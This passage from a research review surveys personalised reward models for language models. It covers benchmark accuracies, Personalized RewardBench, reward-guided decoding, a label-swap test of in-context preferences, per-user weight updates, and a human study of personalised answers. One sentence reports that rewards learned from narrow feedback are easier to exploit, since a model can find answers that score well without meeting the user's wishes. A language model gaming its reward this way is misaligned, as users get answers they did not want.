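| LoRE (personalised) | 82.6% | 66.0% |
| Variational preference learning (personalised) | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| PReF (personalised) | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Shared | 73.7% | 77.9% |

Two of the personalised models were far more accurate than the shared one when there were two clear styles and each new user gave 100 comparisons. When preferences were varied and each new user gave about 15 comparisons, the shared model was the most accurate. Its lead over PReF was about as large as the variation between runs, so the results in this second setting are better evidence that personalisation did not help than that it did harm.

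One likely reason is that a personal reward is learned from little data. Huang and colleagues got around this for personal driving rewards by using a few chosen features, but a reward model has to judge almost any text. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that rewards learned from limited and narrow feedback are also easier to exploit, because a language model can find answers that score well but aren't what the user wanted.

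For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues built 2,830 pairs of answers in which one answer met the user's personal criteria and the other was designed to avoid them. The best general model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer 72 to 76% of the time without any information about the user. No reward model fine-tuned for personalisation exceeded 68%.

But the chosen answers were also somewhat better in general. Human raters gave them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones about 4.4, so a general model could often succeed by picking the more helpful answer. The dataset also has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several. A fairer comparison is with a standard Bradley–Terry model fine-tuned from the same base model. Variational preference learning beat it in two of the three subject areas, by about 10 and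 6 points, and was one point behind in the other.

### From better rankings to better answers

A reward model that ranks existing answers well may still be a poor guide for writing new ones. Training a separate language model for each user is expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used the personal reward to steer a shared one. At each step, the program chooses the next word, or piece of a word, with the highest value of

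log π(word) + λ · R(text so far, word)

Here π is the language model's probability for the word, R is the user's reward, and λ is the weight on that reward. The reward model has to score unfinished text, although it was trained on finished answers.

On TLDR, accuracy at ranking finished answers was only weakly related to how well the combined score ranked them. LoRE kept an accuracy of about 81%, but most of the other personalised models did worse than the language model without any reward. In a further test, Rezk and colleagues had the language model write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose ranking accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles of almost the same quality.

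Wang, Mu and colleagues also found that large gains in ranking accuracy led to smaller gains when the reward model was used to train a language model. Adapting their sparse reward model to 50 examples of a preference for creativity made it 31 points more accurate. When they trained a language model on the adapted reward, its answers won 53.0% of comparisons against those from a model trained on the unadapted reward and lost 45.5%.

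In the title-writing test, Rezk and colleagues found that a simpler method, putting relevant examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt, did better than any personal reward. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, it beat the best reward-based method by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.

A reward model that receives a user's past comparisons in its prompt may make little use of which answers the user preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected labels in these examples, so that they described someone with the opposite preferences. About 86% of the predictions that had been right stayed the same.

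The reward models did use the examples, since including them raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. But the models seem to have relied on other clues, such as the subjects of the user's earlier questions. This matters a great deal for a user who asks about the same subjects as everyone else but wants different answers. It may matter less for writing titles, where copying the subjects and phrasing of the examples can be enough.

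The researchers' remedy is to write each comparison into a small set of weights W that belongs to the user:

W_new = W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v comes from the part of the network that computes the reward, and η sets the size of the step. The update favours answers that resemble the chosen one, and swapping the labels reverses the update. This method raised accuracy by up to 5.85 points over the best earlier methods. It also makes the system harder to inspect, because a user can read comparisons in a prompt but can't recover them from W.

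### What people think of personalised answers

The studies described so far judged success by recorded choices or by overlap with existing text. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, instead asked people to compare personalised answers with generic ones. They used a language model to extract facts and preferences about each user from 550 real conversations with about 50 users, then asked three human raters which of these were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then answered the prompt with and without the relevant facts and preferences.

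The raters judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be worse than the generic ones or tied with them. Even the best models' personalised answers scored only slightly above neutral on average, and some models' answers became worse. When the researchers trained reward models to predict the ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings reached only about 0.3.

That figure looks less damning because the raters' agreement with one another was also about 0.33. They were judging for strangers and may have disagreed because they had to guess what each user would like. A low correlation with their ratings therefore doesn't show that a user's own preferences are equally hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues say the user should ideally be the judge.

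The study also found mistakes that could spoil an answer before a reward model scores it. The language model inferred from a single translation request that somebody was learning French, and from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. Language models also rated 40 to 60% of the extracted facts as relevant to a given prompt, while each human rater chose about 20%. As judges, several of the models gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but the human raters showed almost no such preference.

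These mistakes are easier to repair than a wrong value of z, because the facts are written in ordinary language. In a small test, a classifier trained on human judgements flagged doubtful facts and the language model revised them. The share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. The user could also check the facts, and would know at once whether a statement such as "the user is learning French" was true.
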